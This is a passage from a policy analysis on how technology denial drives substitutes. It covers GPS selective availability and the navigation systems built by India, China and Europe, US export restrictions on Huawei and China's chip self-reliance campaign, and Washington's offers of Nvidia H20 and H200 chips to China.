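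A GPS receiver picks up satellite signals but doesn't transmit, so the United States can't learn from the satellites who is using GPS or where they are. In China's first navigation system, BeiDou-1, by contrast, a user's device had to transmit through a satellite to a ground station. The station calculated the device's position, so the system's operators knew where the user was.

GPS satellites send a civilian signal that anyone can read and encrypted signals for the US military and allies to whom it gives the keys. Until 2000 the military also added a deliberate error to the civilian signal, called selective availability. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), this made a user's calculated position wander unpredictably by up to 100 metres, and occasionally more. Users could remove much of the error using corrections broadcast from a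 second receiver at a known location. The US Coast Guard ran such a correction service while the military was still adding the error.

President Clinton ended selective availability at midnight on 1 May 2000. He promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000). The US government's account, *Selective Availability*, gives typical errors of 10 to 20 metres after the change. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made the decision to end it much harder to reverse.

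But Clinton kept another way to deny GPS to an enemy. In the *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading*, he said the United States had shown it could selectively deny GPS signals in a particular region. One satellite's signal covers about a third of the Earth, so its operators cannot switch it off over just one country. They could not limit selective availability to one region either. Armed forces can instead jam the civilian signal, which is very faint when it reaches the ground, by transmitting noise on the same frequency from nearby. Their own receivers keep working if the military signal uses frequencies that the jammer leaves clear.

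Washington can therefore deny a country the military signal by refusing it the keys, but to take away the civilian signal in one area, it has to put jammers within range. People who retell the two crisis stories tend to confuse these two kinds of denial.

### The Kargil claim

In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and it fought until July to remove them. Indian accounts of the war often say that India asked for GPS data and the United States refused.

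Later versions of the claim trace back to a *Times of India* article of 5 April 2014, fifteen years after the Kargil War. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites the article for the claim but adds the word "reportedly". Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014) repeats the article's wording that GPS data for the region was among the first things the Indian military sought. eoPortal's *IRNSS (Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System)* dates the launch of the second satellite in India's own navigation system to 4 April 2014, the day before the article appeared.

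When a reader asked whether the story was true, Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer and defence analyst, replied that he had found no public official information about a refusal, only a few media references (Lele 2016). Bharath Gopalaswamy repeats the story in a book excerpted in Swarajya's *Why India Decided To Develop Its Own GPS*, but he also says that no official record exists.

India did not need permission to use the civilian signal, and its air force used it during the war. Indian Defence Review describes MiG-21 pilots navigating with stopwatches and handheld GPS receivers in the cockpit. According to a Carnegie report quoted by Canary Trap, only one squadron had GPS fitted when the fighting began. Selective availability was still on for everyone using the civilian signal, and a 100-metre error is serious when the target is a bunker on a ridge.

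India may well have asked for the more accurate military signal and been refused, especially since its nuclear tests had angered Washington a year earlier. Other versions make less sense. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) says the United States refused GPS access that would have revealed where the Pakistani army was. A GPS receiver can only find its own position, so India would have needed photographs or other intelligence to find Pakistani soldiers.

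India then spent several years looking for another supplier. Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher* (2003) reports that in October 2003 India's foreign minister pledged €300 million to Galileo, Europe's planned navigation system. Gopalaswamy writes that the talks failed because India worried about China's part in the project and about who else would receive the data. India next turned to Russia's GLONASS, and Space Daily's *India To Use Russian GLONASS Navigation System* (2005) describes a deal under which Indian rockets would launch two Russian satellites. Russia offered data accurate enough for military use, but according to Gopalaswamy it withheld the codes that precision missiles needed. GLONASS had also shrunk from 24 satellites in 1995 to eight by 2006.

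In May 2006 India approved a regional system of seven satellites, later named NavIC. In an announcement carried by SpaceNews (2006), the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) listed uses from aviation and mobile phones to fisheries, and promised that the whole system would be "under Indian control". ISRO did not mention Kargil there, but it might have left a military grievance out of an announcement meant for industry even if that grievance was a motive.

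By 2014 officials were talking more openly about the risk of being denied service. Purushothaman (2015), in *India's Strategic Guardian of the Sky*, quotes S. Ramakrishnan, who directed one of ISRO's main centres, as warning that "some countries can deny you the service in times of conflict". Ramakrishnan called this a form of arm twisting that a country should protect itself against. His remark comes from the same *Times of India* article. The risk he described is a good reason to build NavIC even if nobody refused India anything in 1999, but his remark does not confirm that anybody did.

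### The missiles China lost in 1996

In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island before its presidential election. Chan reports in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* that, more than a decade later, a retired senior Chinese officer said the first of three missiles had hit its target but the military had lost track of the other two. The officer blamed the United States for denying China GPS and said the humiliation had led China to build its own global system.

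Chan doesn't name the officer and describes this as the first time a senior military official had made the claim. The article also wrongly connects the 1996 crisis to a statement about "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, did not make until 1999. That could be the reporter's mistake, but it is a reason to be careful with an account that depends so heavily on one anonymous person's memory.

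Selective availability is a poor explanation for the lost missiles. It already applied everywhere, and an error of 100 metres would not make an army lose a missile. American forces could have jammed the civilian signal, but the missiles or the equipment tracking them could also have failed.

China had wanted independent satellite navigation long before the 1996 crisis. Liu (2020), in *Satellite Supremacy*, traces the effort to 1986, when Deng Xiaoping started a national technology programme that included it, and China began building BeiDou-1 in 1994. The crisis may have made the military more willing to pay for a better system.

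### China's short partnership with Galileo

China also tried sharing someone else's system. On 30 October 2003 it signed an agreement with the European Union to take part in Galileo, becoming the first partner from outside the EU, and pledged €200 million. Times Higher Education reported that €70 million was for development and €130 million was for putting the system into service. Most of the first €70 million would fund work in China. According to TerraDaily, €5 million of it was an entrance fee, and the other €65 million was for technology and equipment that Chinese companies and institutes would develop.

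That work did not involve the sensitive parts of Galileo. Early Chinese projects covered applications for fishing, the effect of the upper atmosphere on signals, and standards for location services. China also wanted access to the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for police, armed forces and other government users, but SpaceNews reported that Europe would not open it to governments outside Europe. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, thinks China had hoped to launch Galileo satellites on its own rockets and, above all, to learn how to build a modern system. Dinerman saw little reason for China to accept a minor role once the Europeans had ruled out full membership.

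In 2006 Chinese officials told the Europeans that China would expand BeiDou, which then had three satellites, into a global system. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* quotes a Chinese space industry representative as later saying of the partnership, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited."

China also planned to broadcast on the frequency that Europe wanted for its encrypted service. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese* reports that China refused to change frequencies at a meeting in December 2008. In a war, European forces would be unable to jam BeiDou on that frequency without jamming their own signal too. China, which had earlier asked for access to Europe's military-grade signal, now had some influence over when Europe could safely use it.

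Europe later excluded Britain, a much closer partner than China. In June 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the EU, members of the European Space Agency agreed to start buying the next phase of Galileo under rules that barred British companies from bidding. *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018) reports that British ministers called the decision "completely unacceptable". Britain studied building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020. It had much less to fear from exclusion than China did, because it could still use GPS and Galileo's open signal and, as an American ally, had access to the military GPS signal.

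### What the substitutes cost and how well they work

| System | Start | Cost | Service | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou, China | Research from 1986, construction from 1994 | Billions of yuan in a decade for the second generation alone, according to Chan | Asia-Pacific from 2012, global from 2020 | Global, with more than 40 satellites |
| Galileo, EU | Approved in March 2002 | €3.2 billion to build and €220 million a year to run, by an early estimate | Global from 2016 | Global |
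| NavIC, India | Approved in May 2006 | About $375–380 million by March 2017 | Regional from 2018 | Four satellites able to give positions, the minimum |

Galileo cost far more than estimated and arrived years after its 2010 target. China can now share BeiDou with others. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) notes that China gives Pakistan the military-grade signal, the kind of access Europe refused China.

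NavIC has done much worse. In 2006, ISRO expected to finish it in five or six years, but it launched the first satellite only in July 2013. Six of the 11 navigation satellites India had launched by April 2026 failed completely or partly. Many of the failures involved atomic clocks bought from Switzerland, even though the system was meant to end dependence on foreigners. Another satellite, launched in January 2025, never reached its final orbit because a valve in its engine did not open.

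ISRO's *IRNSS-1F successfully completed its mission life of 10 years* (2026) reports that the clock on the satellite IRNSS-1F stopped on 13 March 2026, three days after the satellite completed its planned ten-year life. That left NavIC, India's navigation system, with three satellites usable for positioning, one fewer than a receiver needs to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026) reports that the government admitted to parliament in July that NavIC could no longer provide positions without help from other systems. NavIC could still broadcast the time.

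India launched a replacement, NVS-03, on 30 October. IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) reports that the satellite entered service on 3 December and restored positioning with four satellites. NVS-03 carries an Indian atomic clock as well as imported ones. There is no spare, and one of the four satellites, IRNSS-1B, has been in orbit since April 2014, past its design life of 10 to 12 years. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, told reporters that better civilian service would have to wait until all seven satellites were in place, according to The New Indian Express' *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service* (2026).

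The months without independent positioning did little visible harm, because most Indian receivers also use other systems. Madhyamam's *Government says NavIC cannot provide standalone navigation after satellite setback* reports that the armed forces were combining NavIC with GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. The Indian military still relied partly on GPS, which Washington had supposedly denied it during the Kargil war 27 years earlier. That is sensible in peacetime but would be risky in a war in which the United States wanted to restrain India.

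### Whether denial caused the substitutes

Europe had no comparable story of being denied GPS when it built Galileo. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* recounts that American analysts asked why Europeans would spend €3.6 billion to duplicate something they could use for free. One answer is that GPS belonged to another country's military, which might have different priorities in a crisis. European ministers approved Galileo almost two years after Clinton had ended selective availability, so his decision evidently did not persuade them to rely on GPS alone.

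The military success of GPS also encouraged imitation. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, other countries noticed how much GPS had helped American forces against Iraq in 1991, and several began preparing similar systems during the 1990s. A government could want its own system to guide its missiles even if it expected that Washington would never interfere with GPS.

India is the best candidate for a country that built a substitute because it was denied access, but the timing weakens the case. It approved NavIC seven years after Kargil, having first tried to buy into two foreign systems. It later let NavIC fall below the number of satellites needed to work, so Kargil seems to have done more to motivate starting the programme than maintaining it. China's programme began before the alleged denial of 1996, which is more plausibly a reason China sped up than a reason it started.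 In the later case of American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, a documented denial came before much of the effort to find substitutes.

The American experience with GPS is discouraging for a leader trying to reassure a rival. The United States improved a free service for the whole world and later bought satellites without the feature it had once used to degrade the signal. But it openly kept the ability to jam the signal in a war, as any military power would, so a rival planning for that war still had reason to build its own system.

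A country that builds its own navigation system as a backup can still benefit from GPS, because a phone can use GPS and BeiDou signals together and often gets a more accurate position from both. In Hirschman's terms, the country still gains from GPS but would be hurt less by losing it, so the United States has less influence over it. AI chips are harder to combine in this way, because a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips has less to spend on Chinese ones.

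## Huawei and China's campaign for technological self-reliance

The US government published its decision to cut off Huawei in the Federal Register, its official journal. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, sold about a fifth of the world's smartphones in 2019 and led the world in telecoms network equipment. It relied on American companies for many of its essential parts and software. By 2026 it had replaced many of these suppliers, lost most of its phone business outside China, and become the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Analysts disagree about how much of this the American restrictions caused, since Huawei had been preparing for them for years.

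### How the United States cut Huawei off

Exporters need a licence to send anything covered by US export rules to the foreign companies and other bodies on the US Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, with effect from 16 May 2019, and stated that licences would normally be refused. The Commerce Department acted mainly because of a criminal case accusing Huawei of supplying Iran in breach of US sanctions. Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, reports that a New York jury convicted the company in November 2026 of bank fraud linked to Iran and of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Huawei rejects the verdicts.

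A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies are on the list. A majority can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one. Any one department can therefore stop the committee from restoring a company's supplies, even if the others want to reassure China.

American companies made up 33 of Huawei's 92 main suppliers and received about a third of its spending, according to *Backfire* (2025), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Until August 2020, the Commerce Department issued 90-day licences that let Huawei keep receiving some technology, such as software updates. By the time they ended, Huawei had lost its licence for Google's version of the Android phone system and for Google's app store, the Play Store. Anyone may use Android's open-source core, and Huawei already did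 in China, where the government blocks Google's services. The loss therefore mainly hurt its sales abroad.

Washington found it harder to cut off Huawei's chip supply. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chips, and TSMC manufactured the most advanced ones in Taiwan. The 2019 restrictions covered American goods and foreign goods with substantial American content, so TSMC could keep supplying Huawei. In May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced the foundry rule. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and foreign ones now needed a licence to make Huawei's chips with American machines or software. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, quoted in Converge Digest, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort" but said it was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". Foundries had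 120 days to deliver chips already in production. In August, the department extended the rule to foreign chips that Huawei bought from other designers.

TSMC was not an American company, but it could not make advanced chips without American equipment. This gave Washington the kind of power that Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Huawei's suppliers could still apply for licences, and the Commerce Department let Intel and Qualcomm sell it some less advanced products from November 2020. The department revoked those licences in May 2024. Microsoft's licence to put Windows on Huawei laptops expired in March 2025.

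### What happened to Huawei's phones

Huawei's share of global smartphone shipments fell from 20 per cent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 per cent by December 2024. Its share in China fell from 38 per cent in 2020 to about 5 per cent in 2021, then recovered to about 18 per cent by April 2025. Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, to a group of private and state-backed investors in 2020. Huawei sold the brand, for 100 billion yuan, so that Honor could keep importing foreign chips. The two brands together averaged 29 per cent of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024.

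Huawei's network business held up much better, taking about 31 per cent of world revenue from mobile network equipment. ITIF puts Huawei's total revenue in 2024 at $124 billion, below its 2020 peak. China supplied 71 per cent of that revenue, up from 59 per cent in 2019. Huawei survived largely because it could sell to a big home market where its government favoured it.

Huawei released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. More than a billion devices now run it, including phones, tablets and laptops. An operating system also needs apps, and outside developers have to write most of them. In a radio interview carried by WUGA (2026), Huawei's Alan Fan talked more about the companies and services around Google than about chips or software. Huawei had to replace those companies and services with its own ecosystem.

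In 2023 Huawei put a new HiSilicon processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made it with a 7-nanometre process. These figures name generations of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same space. The chip surprised Washington, but HiSilicon had already designed a 7-nanometre phone chip with TSMC in 2018. Huawei had spent several years getting back to that generation, while TSMC's other customers moved on to newer ones. According to the WUGA interview, Huawei phones sometimes overheat but have attractive features such as folding screens.

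### The gap in AI chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's leading alternative to Nvidia's, the New York Times reported on 26 November 2026. According to Stan's summary of the report, Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, and works with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies to adapt their models to its chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the newspaper that it became "a company of our own country" after the American crackdown, and asked the reporters to thank President Trump. Ren expects China to overtake the United States in chips eventually.

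*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. The table gives the main figures from the full report.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, measured in Nvidia H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |
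| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of simple calculations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Rough price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips in the largest system with the fastest links | 8,192, due late in the year | 72 |

For another common type of calculation, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 2025, ITIF reported that another Huawei chip, the Ascend 910D, was expected to match the H100.

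Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them into one system. This works best when most communication is between neighbouring chips, because messages to distant chips pass through shared and sometimes crowded links. Software is another weakness. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

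Memory is the main limit on how many good chips Huawei can make. AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so the best chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of several stacked layers. Chinese factories have only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

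The processors also contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Washington had tried to end TSMC's sales to Huawei, but Huawei obtained the silicon illicitly through a scheme that Rhodium Group, a research firm, calls the "Sophgo subterfuge", after a Chinese chip designer. Internal US government estimates put Huawei's production capacity for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend chips, while estimates that counted the TSMC silicon reached 700,000 or more. Much of China's substitute for foreign chips therefore came from TSMC.

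Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. SMIC also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its transistors will probably remain about half as dense as TSMC's until the end of the decade. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia makes now.

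### The doctrine behind the spending

Self-reliance is China's policy of replacing foreign technology that others could cut off. Chinese leaders had pursued it for decades, but an earlier American ban made it more urgent. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of network equipment, which soon had to stop its main operations. Washington lifted the ban that July after ZTE paid a large fine.

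In the month of the ban, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, began a series of 35 articles under the heading "What is strangling us?" Each described a chokepoint technology, one that China could not yet make well enough and that foreign suppliers could withhold. The series covered lithography machines, chips, operating systems and less famous products such as bearing steel. By August 2020 Huawei had lost its supplier of advanced chips and its licensed phone software. A month later Bai Chunli, then president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the American list of restricted technologies into its own list of research tasks.

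At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable". Under this standard, China can use foreign parts that its own companies could quickly replace, but a system that needs a foreign company's permission to work is a problem however well it performs.

Chinese leaders pursue technological self-reliance through what they call the new whole-nation system. The state chooses a few technologies and directs ministries, companies, universities and banks towards them, as it once did for the atomic bomb. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits and basic software. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026), from the Japanese business magazine FACTA, describes a national strategy to reach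 70 per cent domestic production by 2028. ITIF reports that Huawei has received more than 215 billion yuan (about $30 billion) from the central and Shenzhen governments to acquire two chip plants and build at least three others.

Funding factories does not guarantee buyers for their chips, so the government has also tried to create demand. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. State-owned companies are also large customers. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), from the state media outlet Global Times, presents a China Telecom tender for about 5,248 AI servers as a real-world test of the country's homegrown technology.

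### Which offers China can accept

A policy of self-reliance doesn't depend much on whether American leaders mean well. Even if the United States sincerely promised to keep selling chips, it could still stop, and a later president could have different intentions. Washington allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei for more than three years, then withdrew permission. Hosted access to an American model would be even easier to withdraw.

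Chinese officials can still accept Nvidia's chips as a stopgap while local factories are short of capacity, since chips already delivered would keep working under an embargo. But if these chips are plentiful and cheap, Chinese companies have little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, and Huawei doesn't learn what is wrong with it. Epoch AI suggests that demanding customers helped make Nvidia's software as good as it is, and that Chinese AI laboratories could do the same for Huawei. By this reasoning, a generous offer of chips can harm China's campaign for self-reliance more than a limited one.

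Offers of lithography machines, memory technology and the knowledge of how to use them would fit the doctrine best, because they would help China make its own chips and leave it less exposed to the next embargo. Washington least wants to give these, since they could close the gap permanently. Downloadable model weights are easier for both governments to accept, since a Chinese company could keep its copy but would still need chips to run it.

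Beijing bends its doctrine of self-reliance when following it would hold back Chinese AI too much. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst's estimate that Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

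A state-funded data centre can accept worse chips because it doesn't have to compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba do have to compete with American models, and the months their engineers spend fixing Ascend software delay their work on the next model. Each time Washington offers Nvidia chips, Beijing therefore has to choose between accepting them, which helps Chinese AI companies now, and refusing them, which protects the customer base Huawei needs.

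### What self-reliance costs

The policy makes it slower for Chinese AI companies to get chips. Kok and colleagues cite a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC is working at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres and can probably manage. Younger companies such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from these larger rivals, so the push for independence from foreign suppliers could leave start-ups dependent on their domestic competitors. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad.

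Weaker chips also deliver less computing power for the money. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much peak computing speed per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The disadvantage depends on the task, however, because the two chips move about the same amount of data per dollar, and data movement often limits how fast a model can answer users.

More spending cannot quickly remove the shortage. In June 2026 Chinese officials drafted a data centre plan costing $295 billion. At $20,000 a chip, all the Ascend processors Huawei makes this year would cost about $30 billion, roughly a tenth of that. Data centres also need buildings, power and networks, and other Chinese companies make AI chips, but for now the country seems much shorter of chips than of money to buy them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute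 gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### Did the restrictions create a competitor?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a "failure" in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and has argued that they encourage China to build its own chips. Huang had an obvious interest in selling more Nvidia chips, but others agree. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, notes that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because Washington may have tightened its controls in response to improvements in Chinese chips, and the AI boom would have drawn money into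 chips anyway.

ITIF argues more fully that the controls backfired, citing HarmonyOS, Huawei's record research spending in 2023 and 2024, and its own estimate that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. But much of its evidence concerns what Huawei did before the 2019 controls. In 2012 a US congressional committee published a hostile report on the company. Huawei more than tripled its research spending in real terms between 2013 and 2020, released an early operating system for small devices in 2015, and joined SMIC that year in a venture to develop better chip manufacturing. Its stocks of raw materials and components grew by 86 per cent between 2017 and 2018. The day after Washington announced the controls, HiSilicon's head wrote that the company had been preparing a "spare tire" for Huawei's survival.

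This record weakens the claim that the Entity List created the substitutes. ITIF itself finds that Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the restrictions than before them. Research took a larger share of revenue, averaging about 20 per cent from 2019 to 2023, but probably in part because revenue fell. The $33 billion estimate assumes that, without the restrictions, a third of Huawei's operating costs would have continued to go to American suppliers. That share seems too high for a company that had been trying for years to rely on them less.

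Still, Huawei had been preparing specifically for American restrictions, so the threat of them may have started work that the restrictions themselves only sped up. The Chinese government had already paid for BeiDou when it could have used GPS for free, and it would probably have tried to replace American chips even if the United States had kept selling them. Progress would probably have been slower, because Chinese companies could have bought better American chips and would have had a reason to lobby against any order to use worse domestic ones.

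The controls also both help and limit Huawei. The US refusal to sell chips sends customers to Huawei, and ITIF reports that the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 boosted the Ascend 910C almost immediately. But the US and its allies also refuse to sell lithography machines and memory, which limits how many of those customers Huawei can serve. In 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so Huang can cite the demand as evidence that the controls help Huawei, while their supporters can cite the backlog as evidence that they constrain it.

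The slow pace of the cut-off also gave Huawei time to prepare. In the fifteen months between the Entity List decision and the final tightening in August 2020, it stockpiled chips from TSMC and released HarmonyOS. ITIF thinks the United States might have been able to cripple the company around 2010 but had missed its chance by the late 2010s.

Lifting the restrictions now would not restore the old relationship. Dan Wang, an analyst at Stanford interviewed in the WUGA broadcast, says Huawei is now "a hungrier company". It has already paid for its own operating system and chip plants, and it has seen American licences expire. If Washington let Huawei use Google's apps and TSMC's factories again, it might well do so, but it would have little reason to close down the replacements it has built.

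## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips: offered by Washington, resisted by Beijing

While Huawei was still short of good AI chips, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 in July 2025 and the much faster H200 that December. Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but their government discouraged H20 purchases and let in only small numbers of H200s. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

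### The H20 and Lutnick's remark

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within the limits. The H20 does the arithmetic used in training only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's H100, but its fast memory suits it to inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). It sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about 12 per cent of its data centre revenue.

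Washington reversed its decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made his "addicted" remark on CNBC on 15 July. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* reports that he also said the United States was holding back its best three chips and wanted China to keep using "the fourth one down". This was a sensible way to defend the sale to Americans who thought it dangerous, but Chinese officials could hear the interview too.

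According to Engadget, which cites the Financial Times, three Chinese agencies then stepped up efforts to move companies onto Chinese chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop new H20 orders until it finished a security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Both notices were informal, so Beijing could later relax them without publicly changing its policy.

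In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Washington granted licences that month, but Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), records only about $60 million in H20 revenue under them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders "never materialized".

### The backdoor allegations

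The Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, two weeks after the interview. It asked the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a machine. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking features, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It didn't name the experts or publish any test of an H20.

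Nvidia denied the allegation at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He also argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This argument was aimed at Washington, where some politicians wanted more control over exported chips.

The best-known proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Within six months of becoming law, it would have required exported advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill's supporters wanted to catch smugglers who buy chips in one country and send them to China.

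One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a trusted computer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network could be busy. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could have another machine answer for it.

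A check like this shows roughly where a chip is, but it can't read the chip's data or switch the chip off. A buyer might still reasonably worry, because Nvidia would control the software that runs the check and could later update it to disable a chip that failed the check or did not reply. A data centre could refuse the update, but might then lose support or security fixes.

The Chinese regulator conflated the claim that the H20 contained a backdoor with an American bill about future chips. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a backdoor, and the bill is not evidence of one. But some American lawmakers did want chips in foreign data centres to transmit their location, and Nvidia could not promise that Congress would never require this. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, which made location tracking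 look less hypothetical.

### A better chip, with a 25 per cent payment

The H200 does the arithmetic for training AI models more than six times as fast as the H20. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said the company could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* quotes his condition that "25% will be paid to the United States of America".

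According to Nvidia's annual report, the chips first had to go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and Nvidia would pay a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why Washington collected the money as an import tariff. American officials would also handle every chip before a Chinese customer did, which probably did not reassure anyone in Beijing who believed the claim that the chips had backdoors.

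In January 2026, Washington began to consider applications for H200 exports case by case. The same month, China blocked the chips at customs. Two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000. By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China's central government was not letting companies buy them because it wanted the companies to invest in Chinese chips.

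The National Development and Reform Commission had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they might get limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese processors for inference (Reuters, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

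By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted most of the chips that companies bought to stay outside the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Tom's Hardware reported that the first 20,000 had entered the mainland, but The Next Web doubted it. Reuters later confirmed that China had let some in, without saying how many.

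A company can use chips in Hong Kong remotely from an office in Beijing. But Tom's Hardware says Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run all the licensed chips. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Washington was also examining Chinese companies' use of computing power outside the mainland, which the remote access rule of November 2026 later addressed.

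### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data centre products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

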